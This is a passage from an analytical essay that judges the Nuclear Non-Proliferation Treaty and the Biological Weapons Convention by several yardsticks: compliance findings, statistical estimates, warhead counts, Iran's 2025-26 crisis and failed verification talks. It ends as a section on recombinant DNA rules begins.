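The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 98% participation, but four of the world's nine nuclear-armed countries (India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea) do not accept its limits. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that those four had about 4% of the world's warheads in January 2025. The rest belonged to the five countries that the treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states.

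The IAEA's board, on which 35 governments sit, decides whether a country has broken its safeguards agreement. It has made such a finding against six countries:

| Country | First finding | How the activity came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 1991 | Inspections after its defeat in the Gulf War |
| Romania | 1992 | A new government reported what the old one had done |
| North Korea | 1993 | Inspectors' samples did not match its declaration |
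| Libya | 2004 | Its government admitted the programme after secret talks with Britain and the United States |
| Iran | 2005 | An opposition group exposed hidden sites, which inspectors then visited |
| Syria | 2011 | Israel bombed a suspected reactor in 2007 |

Of the 186 parties other than the five nuclear-weapon states, 180 have never been found in breach, a compliance rate of 97%. But routine inspections first exposed the breach in only one of the other six. The same calculation in 1990 would have given a rate of 100%, although Iraq, Romania and North Korea had already broken the rules.

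The six cases differ in seriousness. Romania's breach was an experiment that separated about a tenth of a gram of plutonium, while Iraq had a large weapons programme. The board also does not treat every breach alike. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a small amount of uranium and separated a little plutonium. The board expressed serious concern but did not find the country in non-compliance.

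North Korea is the regime's clearest failure. It joined the treaty in 1985 but did not let inspectors check its declaration until 1992. In 1993 it gave the three months' notice the treaty requires for withdrawal, then suspended the notice with one day left. When it revived the notice in January 2003, it claimed it had to wait only one more day. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

*Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the think tank CSIS, points out that no country has produced nuclear weapons while under the treaty and its safeguards. This record is impressive, but North Korea built much of its capacity to make plutonium while it was a member. If an evaluator stops counting North Korea because it left the treaty, the compliance rate rises slightly, even though the regime lost the member it most needed to restrain.

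### What inspectors can and cannot verify

Inspectors can check whether a country's declaration is correct, meaning that the declared material is where the government said it was. They weigh and sample the material, seal containers and watch sites with cameras. Until the early 1990s, they mostly did this at places the country had declared.

Iraq showed how much this could miss. CSIS reports that after the 1991 war, coalition forces found a covert programme with a weapon design and roughly 36 kg of weapons-grade uranium. The IAEA treats 25 kg as enough for a bomb. Arms control experts later concluded that Iraq might have been less than a year from its first test.

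The IAEA's board responded by reaffirming that inspectors must also check whether a declaration is complete, meaning the country has no hidden material or sites. In 1997 it approved an Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access. CSIS counts 133 countries that have concluded one. Completeness is still much harder to verify than correctness, particularly in countries without the protocol. The IAEA largely missed the Syrian reactor that Israel bombed in 2007.

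Inspectors are even less likely to detect weapons work that uses no nuclear material, such as designing a warhead on a computer. They also cannot verify what a government intends to do with uranium it is allowed to have.

Detecting a breach is separate from stopping it. *What Is Safeguards Effectiveness?*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, notes that the IAEA can report a country to the UN Security Council, but enforcement is up to the Council and other governments. An evaluator could reasonably conclude that inspections worked well in North Korea in 1992 but that the regime as a whole failed there.

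### Iran since June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board again found Iran non-compliant. The reason was Iran's repeated failure since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several sites, according to the text of an IAEA report published by the Iranian news site Tabnak (2026). The board did not find that Iran had built a weapon, and Iran denies trying to build one.

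Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month for their safety. In July Iran adopted a law suspending cooperation with the agency, although the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said a country cannot suspend its safeguards obligations. Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo in September on how inspections could resume. But Iran declared the agreement over on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board passed another resolution on Iran's nuclear programme.

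The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. The heaviest fighting ended in April, but there was still no settlement in November.

The IAEA's statute requires the board to report a finding of non-compliance to the Security Council. The UK government (2026) says the board repeatedly put off reporting Iran to give it time to change course. The board reported Iran in September 2026, 15 months after the finding of non-compliance. According to Al-Monitor (2026), the vote was 23 to 3, with Russia, China and Niger against and 8 abstentions.

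The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that in November inspectors could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kg of Iran's highly enriched uranium, or of another 8,599.6 kg enriched to lower levels. Their only recent visit was to the Bushehr power plant in September, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Iran argues that it does not have to accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack it.

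Grossi wrote in the November report that the IAEA cannot rule out that Iran has diverted declared material, which is different from concluding that it has. Some of the uranium may be under rubble, and Iran may have moved some to a hidden site. Iran's breach of its inspection duties is well established, but nobody outside the country can say with confidence whether Iran has also broken its promise not to build a weapon.

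Iran has not left the treaty. In late November the head of its parliament's national security commission said that members had drafted and registered withdrawal bills and could pass one urgently, but that the country's leadership would have to decide first, according to the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg (2026).

### The forecasts of the 1960s

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Four countries had them at the time, and nine have them now. Supporters of the NPT often credit the treaty with the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which treats Kennedy's figure as an estimate of what would have happened without the regime.

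Kennedy's estimate is weak. He was warning of a danger while his administration wanted a ban on nuclear tests, so he had little reason to choose a cautious figure. Forecasts of this kind also tended to count the countries that would soon be able to build a bomb, but many governments that could have built one had good reasons not to, including the cost, opposition at home and the risk of provoking a neighbour.

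Kennedy's forecast also didn't account for other changes after 1963. The United States strengthened some of its alliances, a credible arsenal became more expensive, and China's test in 1964 led the two superpowers to work together against the further spread of nuclear weapons. Even if the forecast had been sensible in 1963, the treaty would deserve only part of the credit for proving it wrong.

Later forecasters made similar mistakes. William Potter writes in *The NPT & the sources of nuclear restraint* that setbacks after 1995 led many experts to predict a cascade of new nuclear states. He thinks many of these predictions took little account of research on why governments had given up nuclear weapons.

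The choice of baseline largely determines the effectiveness score. In the table below, actual performance is nine nuclear-armed countries, and the optimum is either the five the treaty recognises or none.

| Nuclear-armed countries without the regime (NR) | Score if the optimum is five | Score if the optimum is zero |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 15 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 11 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 |

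### Fuhrmann and Lupu's estimate

Researchers have tried to improve on the forecasts by comparing the treaty's members with non-members. A simple comparison is useless today because three of the four countries that never joined (India, Israel and Pakistan) have nuclear weapons, and they stayed out largely to keep that option open. Most of the useful evidence therefore comes from the treaty's first few decades, when more countries were still outside it.

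Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu reviewed 13 earlier statistical studies in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). Six found that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was associated with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. The studies covered much of the same history, so the split is less informative than it would be if they were independent.

Fuhrmann and Lupu then tried to account for selection, as CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes. Their unit of analysis was the country-year, for example Brazil in 1980. They first estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in each year, as a stand-in for its willingness to join. They then matched country-years inside the treaty with very similar ones outside it, and ran a regression on the matched sample.

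States outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had an estimated 6.65% yearly probability of pursuing nuclear weapons, compared with 1.14% for members, a reduction of about five-sixths. Members were also significantly less likely to acquire a weapon.

These yearly figures are easier to judge over a longer period. The simplest conversion treats each year as a separate chance of starting a programme, so the probability that a country starts at least one in 30 years is 1 − (1 − p)³⁰, where p is the yearly figure. But a country that pursues a bomb from 1975 to 1985 may count as a pursuer in each of those years. If so, and if an average programme lasts ten years, the yearly chance of starting one is only about a tenth of p. The table applies both readings to the 186 parties that the treaty does not recognise as nuclear-weapon states.

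| | Outside the treaty | Inside the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated yearly probability of pursuit | 6.65% | 1.14% |
| Chance over 30 years, if each year is a separate start | 87% | 29% |
| Countries out of 186 | 162 | 54 |
| Chance over 30 years, if programmes last ten years | 18% | 3% |
| Countries out of 186 | 34 | 6 |

The first reading cannot be right for the treaty's members as a whole. CSIS names only five members that secretly pursued weapons (Libya, Iran, Syria, North Korea and Iraq), not 54. Even without the treaty, 162 countries could not all have pursued a bomb, because most lacked the money and scientists.

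The second reading fits the record inside the treaty quite well. Its figure of 34 pursuers outside the treaty is still hard to believe, because it would include a large share of all the countries able to build a bomb. The 6.65% probably describes the kind of country that stayed out, so it makes no sense to apply it to Fiji or Luxembourg. The study therefore supports the claim that the treaty restrained some countries with a real interest in the bomb better than it supports an estimate of how many.

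### Can anyone identify the effect?

CSIS calls the study the most credible statistical answer so far, but doubts that anyone can fully identify the treaty's effect. One problem is that governments hide nuclear programmes, so researchers disagree about when some began and ended. So few countries have built a bomb that reclassifying one or two can change a result.

The more basic problem is that different kinds of country joined the treaty, and they look the same in the data. Some never wanted nuclear weapons and gave up nothing by joining. Others wanted them but joined under pressure, and inspections and the threat of sanctions then kept them from building a bomb. In a few, one government joined willingly and a later one regretted it but did not dare to expel the inspectors. The treaty restrained only the last two kinds of country, but they are hard to identify because any government with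 nuclear ambitions has a strong reason to hide them.

Nobody can assign membership at random, so CSIS borrows a term from two econometricians and suggests that this may be a "fundamentally unidentified question".

Fuhrmann and Lupu accept that they could not measure every influence on a government's preferences. They tested how strong the unmeasured influences would have to be to reverse their finding, and found that they would have to be quite strong. That is reassuring, but the earlier placebo tests, in which trade membership seemed to reduce torture, showed that matching often leaves false effects in place. The influence missing here, how much a government secretly wants a bomb, is also an important one.

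The identification argument is a convincing warning against precise estimates of the treaty's effect, but it does not show that the treaty had none. Historians can still investigate particular decisions.

### Alliances and threats

Sceptics think the treaty mostly records decisions that governments made for other reasons, such as an alliance with a nuclear power. A country under American protection has less need for its own bomb and much to lose by angering the United States.

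In South Korea and Taiwan, the alliance with the United States seems to have mattered more than signing the NPT. South Korea began a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s, after the United States decided to withdraw some of its troops. The United States threatened to reconsider the alliance and pressed France not to sell South Korea a plant for extracting plutonium. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975 and later gave up the plant. Taiwan had joined the treaty by 1970 but still worked towards a weapon. American pressure stopped the work in the 1970s and again in 1988, after a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist defected to the United States.

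Force and sanctions explain other cases. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007, and the 1991 war ended Iraq's programme. Libya gave up its programme in 2003 after years of sanctions and the interception of a ship carrying parts for enrichment machines. South Africa built six weapons while outside the treaty, dismantled them as the Cold War and apartheid were ending, and then joined the treaty in 1991.

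The treaty's effect can be hard to separate from that of domestic politics, as in Australia. Australian leaders hesitated for years to join, partly to keep the nuclear option open. A new government took office in December 1972 and ratified the treaty the following month. That government did not want nuclear weapons, so its conduct after 1973 provides little evidence about whether the treaty restrains states.

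But the treaty may also have made reluctant governments more willing to join. Jeffrey Kaplow argues in *Signing Away the Bomb* that countries hesitate to give up nuclear weapons unless they expect others to comply, and that signs of an effective regime reassure them. Kaplow's examples include Australia and Switzerland. If this is right, the treaty also affected what outsiders expected their neighbours to do, so comparing members with outsiders will miss part of its effect.

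The treaty also made threats more useful. Without it, a government secretly building a bomb would usually have broken no promise, and no inspectors would have had a right to enter. CSIS argues that inspections showed other governments when to apply sanctions or threaten force, and later verified disarmament in Iraq and Libya. It concludes that without the treaty, nuclear weapons would have been easier to build and their spread harder to stop.

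This conclusion is reasonable, but it does not show how many countries the treaty stopped from building nuclear weapons. A fair estimate of what would have happened without the regime removes the treaty and its inspections but keeps American alliances, Israeli air strikes and the cost of building a bomb. Without the regime, South Korea would probably still have come under pressure to end its weapons programme. North Korea might have got its bomb sooner, and some governments that joined the treaty because their neighbours did might have kept open the option of building one. The regime probably changed behaviour, but mostly in combination with pressure from powerful countries.

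### Counting nuclear states

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's paper suggests that the ultimate measure of the regime may be the number of countries that have acquired nuclear weapons since it began. Four have done so since 1970: India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea. Israel probably had its first weapons shortly before then. South Africa later disarmed, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the weapons they inherited from the Soviet Union.

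A net increase of three nuclear-armed states in more than 50 years is a good result by almost any standard, given that dozens of countries could have built a bomb. The regime has come much closer to full success by this yardstick than by any of the others.

### Counting warheads

The record looks very different if the problem is the number of weapons. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group, estimates that the world had about 38,000 warheads in 1970 and about 70,000 in 1986. The Stockholm institute estimated the total for January 2025 at roughly 12,240, with about 9,600 in military stockpiles and the rest waiting to be dismantled.

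The total number of nuclear warheads rose by more than four-fifths in the treaty's first 16 years and has since fallen by more than four-fifths. An evaluator who judged the regime in 1986 would have called it a disaster, although its rules were the same as in 2025. Most of the fall came from separate agreements between Washington and Moscow and from the end of the Cold War, so the NPT deserves only modest credit for it.

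The last of those agreements was New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. It expired on 5 February 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START* (2026), President Putin had proposed keeping its central limits for another year, but President Trump declined and called for a new agreement that would include China. The two countries could now increase their deployed strategic weapons for the first time in more than 35 years.

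New START's expiry did not itself add any warheads, and parts of the treaty had already stopped working. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. But the trend in warhead numbers is no longer clearly downward. China's arsenal grew from about 320 warheads at the start of 2020 to about 600 at the start of 2025. The world total has kept falling mainly because the United States and Russia are still dismantling weapons they retired long ago.

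### Counting the months to a bomb

A third yardstick is how quickly a country could build a weapon. The regime does much worse on this measure because it promises members peaceful nuclear technology, which lets them get close to a bomb legally. Japan is a member in good standing and has more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it stored in Britain and France. The IAEA counts 8 kg of plutonium as enough for a weapon.

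Iran went further by enriching uranium to 60%. A weapon normally requires 90%, but enriching natural uranium from 0.7% to 60% takes about 99% of the work needed to reach 90%, because most of the effort goes into removing the unwanted form of uranium at the start.

The Arms Control Association estimates that about 200 kg of the 60% enriched uranium would be enough for around five warheads after further enrichment. At the same rate, the full 440.9 kg would be enough for 11.

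Iran's 2015 agreement with six world powers was designed to keep it about a year away from having enough uranium for one bomb. It limited enrichment to 3.67%, a limit the NPT does not contain. The United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran later exceeded the agreement's limits. Bombing has since destroyed much of Iran's equipment, but the Arms Control Association says that Iran still has the expertise and probably the key materials. In 2021, inspectors lost track of Iran's production of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, so nobody can be sure how many it has left.

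### The risk of war

Most people worry about the spread of nuclear weapons because it might lead to nuclear war. The 81 years without nuclear use since 1945 show very little about whether the regime reduced this risk. One argument in the regime's favour is that fewer nuclear-armed countries means fewer possible nuclear wars. Nine countries form 36 pairs, while 25 would form 300. But the pairs are not equally dangerous, and India and Pakistan have come closer to war than Britain and France are likely to. Some scholars think that nuclear weapons make war less likely, in which case preventing their spread could do harm.

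Enforcement can also cause wars. The Business Times notes that attacks on Iran twice followed IAEA findings within 18 months, and Trump has long said the current war is meant to prevent an Iranian bomb. The war might reduce the long-run danger if it keeps Iran from building a weapon, but it might equally convince Iran's leaders that they need one. An evaluator who counts only nuclear states would record no change so far and leave out two wars.

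### The disarmament half of the bargain

Many countries without nuclear weapons say that the five recognised powers have broken their side of the bargain. The countries without weapons kept their promise not to build them, while the five kept their arsenals and are now modernising them. At the end of the NPT's 2026 review conference, Iran's delegate called this a manifest violation of the treaty. Iran is not a neutral judge, but Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, also told the nuclear powers that they were wrong to expect others to keep their promises regardless. More than 70 countries have joined a separate treaty, in force since 2021, that bans nuclear weapons.

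The review conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, as the previous two had in 2015 and 2022. According to the UN's account, the fourth draft no longer mentioned the urgency of disarmament, a successor to New START or a commitment not to use nuclear weapons first. It had also dropped criticism of countries modernising or expanding their arsenals. In *The Bomb Wins Again* (2026), Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official, called the outcome a monument to complacency.

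The final disputes were over other issues, however. According to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the United States insisted on language criticising Iran. Iran rejected this language and objected that the text no longer condemned the attacks on its nuclear facilities. In 2022 Russia had objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear plant, and in 2015 the United States had blocked a proposal for a conference on the Middle East. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames both the Iran war and the five powers' unwillingness to discuss disarmament seriously.

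Even an agreed document would have been only an output. The 2010 conference agreed on 64 actions, including steps towards a treaty to stop producing material for bombs, and governments have still not negotiated that treaty. The failure to agree on a document in 2026 is a bad sign for relations between the members, but it did not change anyone's legal obligations.

Defenders of the nuclear powers reply that Article VI requires negotiations, not disarmament by a fixed date, and that arsenals are far smaller than they were in 1986. They also doubt that disarmament would stop other countries from seeking weapons. *Crossing the Nonproliferation-Disarmament Divide* (Scheinman, 2021) describes the evidence linking disarmament steps to specific non-proliferation outcomes as thin. The events of the 1990s support this doubt, since American and Russian arsenals shrank quickly while North Korea continued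 its programme, India and Pakistan tested weapons, and Iran did nuclear work in secret.

The reply is fairly strong on whether smaller arsenals dissuade governments that want the bomb, but weaker on whether disarmament affects other governments. Brazil, for example, has refused to accept the Additional Protocol until the nuclear powers make progress on disarmament. If other countries take a similar view, slow disarmament could leave inspectors with less access even if it leads no country to build a weapon.

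Disarmament is one of the treaty's goals, and the five nuclear-weapon states promised to pursue it, so an evaluator has to assess it whether or not it helps achieve the others. The large cuts to nuclear arsenals after 1986 count in these states' favour. But New START has expired and China's arsenal is growing, so it is hard to argue that the five are now pursuing disarmament in good faith.

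## The ban on biological weapons under each yardstick

Biological weapons are designed to spread disease, and almost every government has promised not to have any. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It has 189 member countries, according to *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (Prior, 2026). Unlike the nuclear treaty, it has the same rule for every member.

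Article I forbids members to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep germs or toxins (poisons that living things make) "of types and in quantities" that have no protective or other peaceful justification. It also bans weapons designed to deliver them. Article II requires members to destroy any such germs, toxins or weapons they already have, or convert them to peaceful use. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already banned the use of biological weapons in war.

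The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members each have a veto. Inspectors would have a hard job anyway, because Article I makes legality depend on purpose. A laboratory that develops vaccines for soldiers may have the same equipment and germs as one that develops weapons.

### A clean record in 1985

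In 1985, the convention had about 100 members. None had admitted a breach, and nobody had taken a complaint to the Security Council. An evaluator who counted only confirmed violations would have calculated a compliance rate of 100%.

Two warnings suggested that the Soviet Union might be breaking the convention. In 1979 an outbreak of anthrax near a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people, which Moscow blamed on contaminated meat. In January 1984 the United States formally accused the Soviet Union of breaking the convention (US State Department, 2025). But the United States was the Soviet Union's main rival, and many scientists doubted another of its charges, that the Soviets had supplied toxins for use in South-East Asia. A careful evaluator might have counted neither warning.

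The record looks very different now:

| Country | Status in 1985 | What it was doing | How this came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Member since 1975 | Running the largest programme ever known | A scientist defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted it in 1992 |
| South Africa | Member since 1975 | Running a small secret programme, begun in 1981 | Investigations around the end of apartheid |
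| China | Member since 1984 | Running a weapons programme, according to the United States | American assessments; China has never declared one |
| Iraq | Had signed but not ratified | Reviving an earlier effort | UN inspections after the 1991 Gulf War |

The Soviet government expanded its programme at about the time it signed the convention. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian drug company but developed weapons. Historians estimate that the whole programme employed around 60,000 people at its peak, in dozens of laboratories and factories. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to Britain.

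Iraq ratified the convention in 1991 because the Security Council required it to after the Gulf War. It had run its biological weapons programme while it was only a signatory, so a count of breaches by members would leave the programme out. UN inspectors then had far more power to search Iraq than any arms control treaty gives, but Iraq denied for four years that it had made biological weapons. Inspectors noticed that it had imported much more laboratory material than its hospitals could use. In July 1995 Iraq admitted production, and in August, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected, it admitted filling bombs and missile warheads.

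None of these discoveries came from the convention's own procedures. When the chance of detection is close to zero, the observed violation rate stays close to zero whatever members do. Discovery also took about ten years for Iraq and nearly 20 for the Soviet Union. If those delays are typical, most of any violations from the past decade are still undiscovered, and a low violation rate for 2026 is no more reliable than the one for 1985.

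### Accusations without an inspector

In April 2025 the US State Department judged that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes and are violating the Biological Weapons Convention. It also raised concerns about China and Iran but did not find either in violation. Two violators among the 186 members it counted would give a compliance rate of 99%, which is nearly as uninformative as a rate of 100%.

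Members have one duty that anyone can check, which is to file the annual reports on relevant laboratories and past weapons programmes that they have promised since 1987. More than 110 members, about 60%, filed in 2024. China has filed every year since 1989, so it does well on a count of reports, but the State Department notes that it has never mentioned the two places where the United States thinks it once produced weapons. In its filings on defence research, Russia consistently says it has nothing new to declare. North Korea filed once, in 1990, and reported nothing.

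The American findings are not neutral evidence either. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* (2020) criticised the annual report on arms control for offering little evidence. According to slides from the Center for the Study of Weapons of Mass Destruction (2021), an American military research centre, the US earlier took the weaker position that it could not confirm that past illegal programmes had ended. By its 2021 report, quoted in a bill in the US Congress, the State Department had concluded that Russia maintains an illegal programme. Its 2025 report cites renovated laboratories and incomplete declarations, but a secretive defensive programme could explain both.

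The United States was also badly wrong in 2003, when it insisted that Iraq still had a biological weapons programme. UN inspectors in Iraq were finding no sign of one, and they were right. Inspections can clear a country as well as expose it, but the convention's members have no way to do either.

Other accusations are just as hard to settle. In February 2026 five European governments concluded from samples that Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader who died in prison in 2024, had been poisoned with a toxin. The German Federal Foreign Office's *Joint Statement by Germany, France, The Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom* (2026) accuses Russia of breaching both the chemical and the biological convention. Russia has said he died of natural causes. According to the encyclopedia article *Biological Weapons Convention*, Russia is the only member ever to have used the formal complaint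 procedure, in 2022, over a debunked story about weapons laboratories in Ukraine. The Security Council rejected its call for an inquiry.

### What the treaty added to a decision already made

President Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969, more than two years before the convention opened for signature. His officials thought these weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal because their effects are slow and hard to predict. They also worried that poorer countries would learn from American research how to kill large numbers of people cheaply. Britain had given up its own offensive programme in the 1950s.

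The convention therefore deserves little credit for the end of the American programme. Britain had already proposed a treaty by 1969, and Nixon endorsed the idea when he announced that the programme would end, so the prospect of a treaty may have helped a little. But he did not make his decision conditional on other countries doing the same. His decision probably helped the treaty more than the treaty influenced his decision, because the United States had little to lose by banning weapons it had just given up.

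The treaty may still have made the decision harder to reverse. Nixon also stopped making chemical weapons in 1969, but the United States started again in 1987, when no treaty yet banned their production. It did not resume making biological weapons, although it was accusing the Soviet Union of making them. The same government faced the same rival in both cases, which makes them worth comparing. The comparison is weaker than the one between the two sets of tanker rules, because American generals had always found chemical weapons more useful.

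Elsewhere, the number of active programmes grew after the convention took effect. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation counts 12 or more countries that have had a biological weapons programme, while a looser count that includes probable and possible cases reaches 23. On the looser count, the number running at once peaked at possibly eight in 1990, when the convention had been in force for 15 years. Most of the programmes were small, and some were short-lived.

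That peak does not show that the treaty failed to change behaviour, because there might have been more programmes without it. The effectiveness score depends on how many more. Taking eight programmes as actual performance and none as the optimum gives:

| Programmes in 1990 without the convention | Score |
|---|---|
| 16 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0 |
| 6 | −0.33 |

The last row describes a serious possibility. The convention may have encouraged Soviet cheating, because once the United States and Britain had given up their weapons, a secret Soviet arsenal would have had no Western equivalent, and without inspections Moscow had little reason to fear exposure. Governments that trusted the treaty also had less reason to look for cheating or to prepare defences.

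The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s and might well have expanded its programme even without the ban. Soviet scientists wanted money to catch up with Western biology, and the military funded them generously. Kanatjan Alibekov, a senior Biopreparat official who moved to the United States in 1992, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too, until he visited their former weapons sites in December 1991. If his colleagues believed the same, inspections might have removed one of their reasons for continuing, and the lack of inspections would be more at fault than the ban itself.

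Soviet records of why the leadership expanded the programme could largely settle this, but most are closed. The State Department notes that Russia has made it a crime to disclose information about the old programme.

The convention helped once the secret Soviet programme was exposed, because it allowed the American and British governments to treat the programme as a breach of Moscow's promises rather than an ordinary military project. Yeltsin ordered an end to it in 1992, and the three countries agreed to visit one another's sites. The visits stopped within a few years and never reached the main Russian military laboratories. Even if the State Department is right about Russia today, there is no public evidence of a programme on the Soviet scale.

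### Why states have hardly used these weapons

Japan made substantial biological attacks on China during the Second World War. The Center for the Study of Weapons of Mass Destruction describes known use since 1945 as very limited. The known cases include a few assassinations and the use of poisons and germs by Rhodesian security forces against insurgents in the 1970s.

The record of biological weapons use is uncertain. Carus (2015), in *The History of Biological Weapons Use*, concluded from a literature review that some supposed attacks never happened or rest on poor evidence. But *What do we really know about the history of biological weapons use?* (2015), a summary of the same research, notes that illicit use has been more common than many people realise, though its effects have been fairly limited. A small attack can also look like a natural outbreak, so some may have escaped notice.

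Large attacks had already stopped 30 years before the convention came into force. A simple before-and-after comparison therefore shows no effect, although the older ban on use may deserve some credit. Over 50 more years without a large attack add little, for the reasons that apply to any rare disaster. To go further, an evaluator has to separate four explanations, each of which predicts something different:

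| Explanation | What we should find if it is right | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| A norm against these weapons | Leaders reject a useful attack as wrong or illegal, even in private | No government defends the weapons in public, but several built them in secret |
| Low military value | Armed forces give them up without a treaty, and use rises if the weapons improve | The United States and Britain gave them up early, but the Soviet Union spent heavily on them |
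| Fear of retaliation | States attack only people who cannot hit back | Iraq did not use its weapons against a nuclear-armed coalition in 1991, while Rhodesia attacked insurgents |
| Luck | Records show attacks that leaders had decided on and that only chance prevented | Almost nothing public, and the most relevant archives are closed |

Iraq is the most informative case. Saddam Hussein had biological weapons ready in 1991 but did not use them, even though he was losing a war. A norm is unlikely to have restrained him, since he had used chemical weapons against Iran and Iraqi Kurds. Fear of retaliation would explain his restraint well, although he may also have doubted that the weapons would work.

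The norm is harder to test. The Eukaryote Writes Blog's *the germy paradox* argues that neither scholars nor military planners seem to have compared the cruelty of biological weapons with that of other weapons in any detail, and so questions the common assumption that the norm exists because biological weapons are unusually cruel. A norm based on disgust rather than on such a comparison could still restrain people. The secrecy of every known programme since 1975 suggests that governments expected consequences if they were caught, which is some evidence that the norm matters and that the convention strengthened it.

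Low military value and fear of retaliation probably explain most of the restraint among the major powers, since both applied well before the treaty took effect in 1975. If low value is the main reason, that restraint could end despite the treaty as advances in biology make the weapons more useful.

Counting only attacks also leaves out accidents and the danger from stockpiles and production. That danger was probably greater in 1985 than in 1972, because the Soviet programme had grown so much. The deaths at Sverdlovsk came from an accident at a military site.

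### Attempts to add verification

In the 1990s, members tried to fix the lack of inspections by negotiating a protocol that would have required countries to declare relevant sites and admit inspectors. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would expose American defence research and company secrets without catching cheats, and the talks collapsed.

A conference of the members revived the subject in 2022 by creating a working group. According to the United Nations (2026), the group is to develop measures to strengthen the convention, "including possible legally-binding measures". Verification is one of its seven topics, which also include scientific advice and help for poorer countries.

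By the end of the August 2026 session, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the text of their final report, according to Richard Guthrie's daily reports from the talks, published by CBW Events as *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The figure overstates their progress because the group works by consensus, and agreement on each paragraph is provisional until every delegation accepts the whole document. The remaining text also covers some of the hardest disputes. One of these, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), is whether governments may refuse to export biological materials and technology that they think could contribute to weapons.

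On verification, the draft would create another working group to discuss possible arrangements, so even complete agreement would not produce inspections. Delegates still disagree about whether these arrangements could be legally binding. The last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, before a full conference of members in 2027. The Italian ambassador who chaired the 2022 conference warned in August that without agreement the whole process "risks imploding".

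The International Science Council's *Strengthening Compliance and Verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) recommends a new body that would grade each member's compliance on a scale, with a right of appeal. A scale would at least let assessors distinguish a late report from a weapons programme. The Trump administration wants a verification system that uses AI. DiNanno told senators in *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department* (2026) that the administration aimed to have one "in the very near term", but did not explain how it would work. Software could search trade records and scientific papers for anomalies, but inspectors would still need permission to enter a suspicious laboratory.

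### Success or failure

On compliance, the convention has done badly where it mattered most. Most members have probably kept their promise, but most never wanted the weapons, while a founding member ran the largest programme in history. The legal scholar Jack Beard made a similar criticism in 2007, arguing that the convention's binding form concealed vague duties and the lack of any means to check them. DiNanno, the American under secretary for arms control, holds that arms control treaties must be verifiable and enforceable to be effective, a stricter test that the convention fails on both counts. The subtitle of Jez Littlewood's 2005 book about the convention, *A Failed Revolution*, refers to the failure of the protocol talks, so it is a verdict on an output rather than on compliance.

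The treaty had mixed results in changing behaviour. It probably helped keep the United States and others from going back to biological weapons, and it helped Western governments press Yeltsin to close the Soviet programme. But it did not stop that programme from growing, and may have encouraged it.

Those who call the convention a success mostly judge it by the state of the world. Guthrie sees an "underlying success" in the fact that biological weapons have not become widespread, and gives the convention "a major part" of the credit. The weapons have indeed not become widespread, but crediting the convention requires an estimate of how many countries would have wanted them without a treaty. The American and British decisions suggest that many would not have. The biodefence expert Daniel Gerstein has called the convention the most important arms control treaty of this century, but a treaty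 can be important because of the danger it addresses, even if it does little to reduce that danger.

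## Genetic engineering rules under each yardstick

In February 1975, a month before the Biological Weapons Convention came into force, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to discuss a danger in their own work. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, note that individual scientists organised this meeting, while states organised the convention. The meeting led to the first major rules on genetic engineering. Governments later made rules for genetically modified (GM) crops, and a norm developed against editing the genes of embryos that will become children.

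### Recombinant DNA

By the early 1970s, biologists could cut DNA from different organisms and join the pieces to make recombinant DNA. They often put it into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. According to *Trust in Science*, biologists worried most about adding genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins, or parts of cancer-causing viruses.

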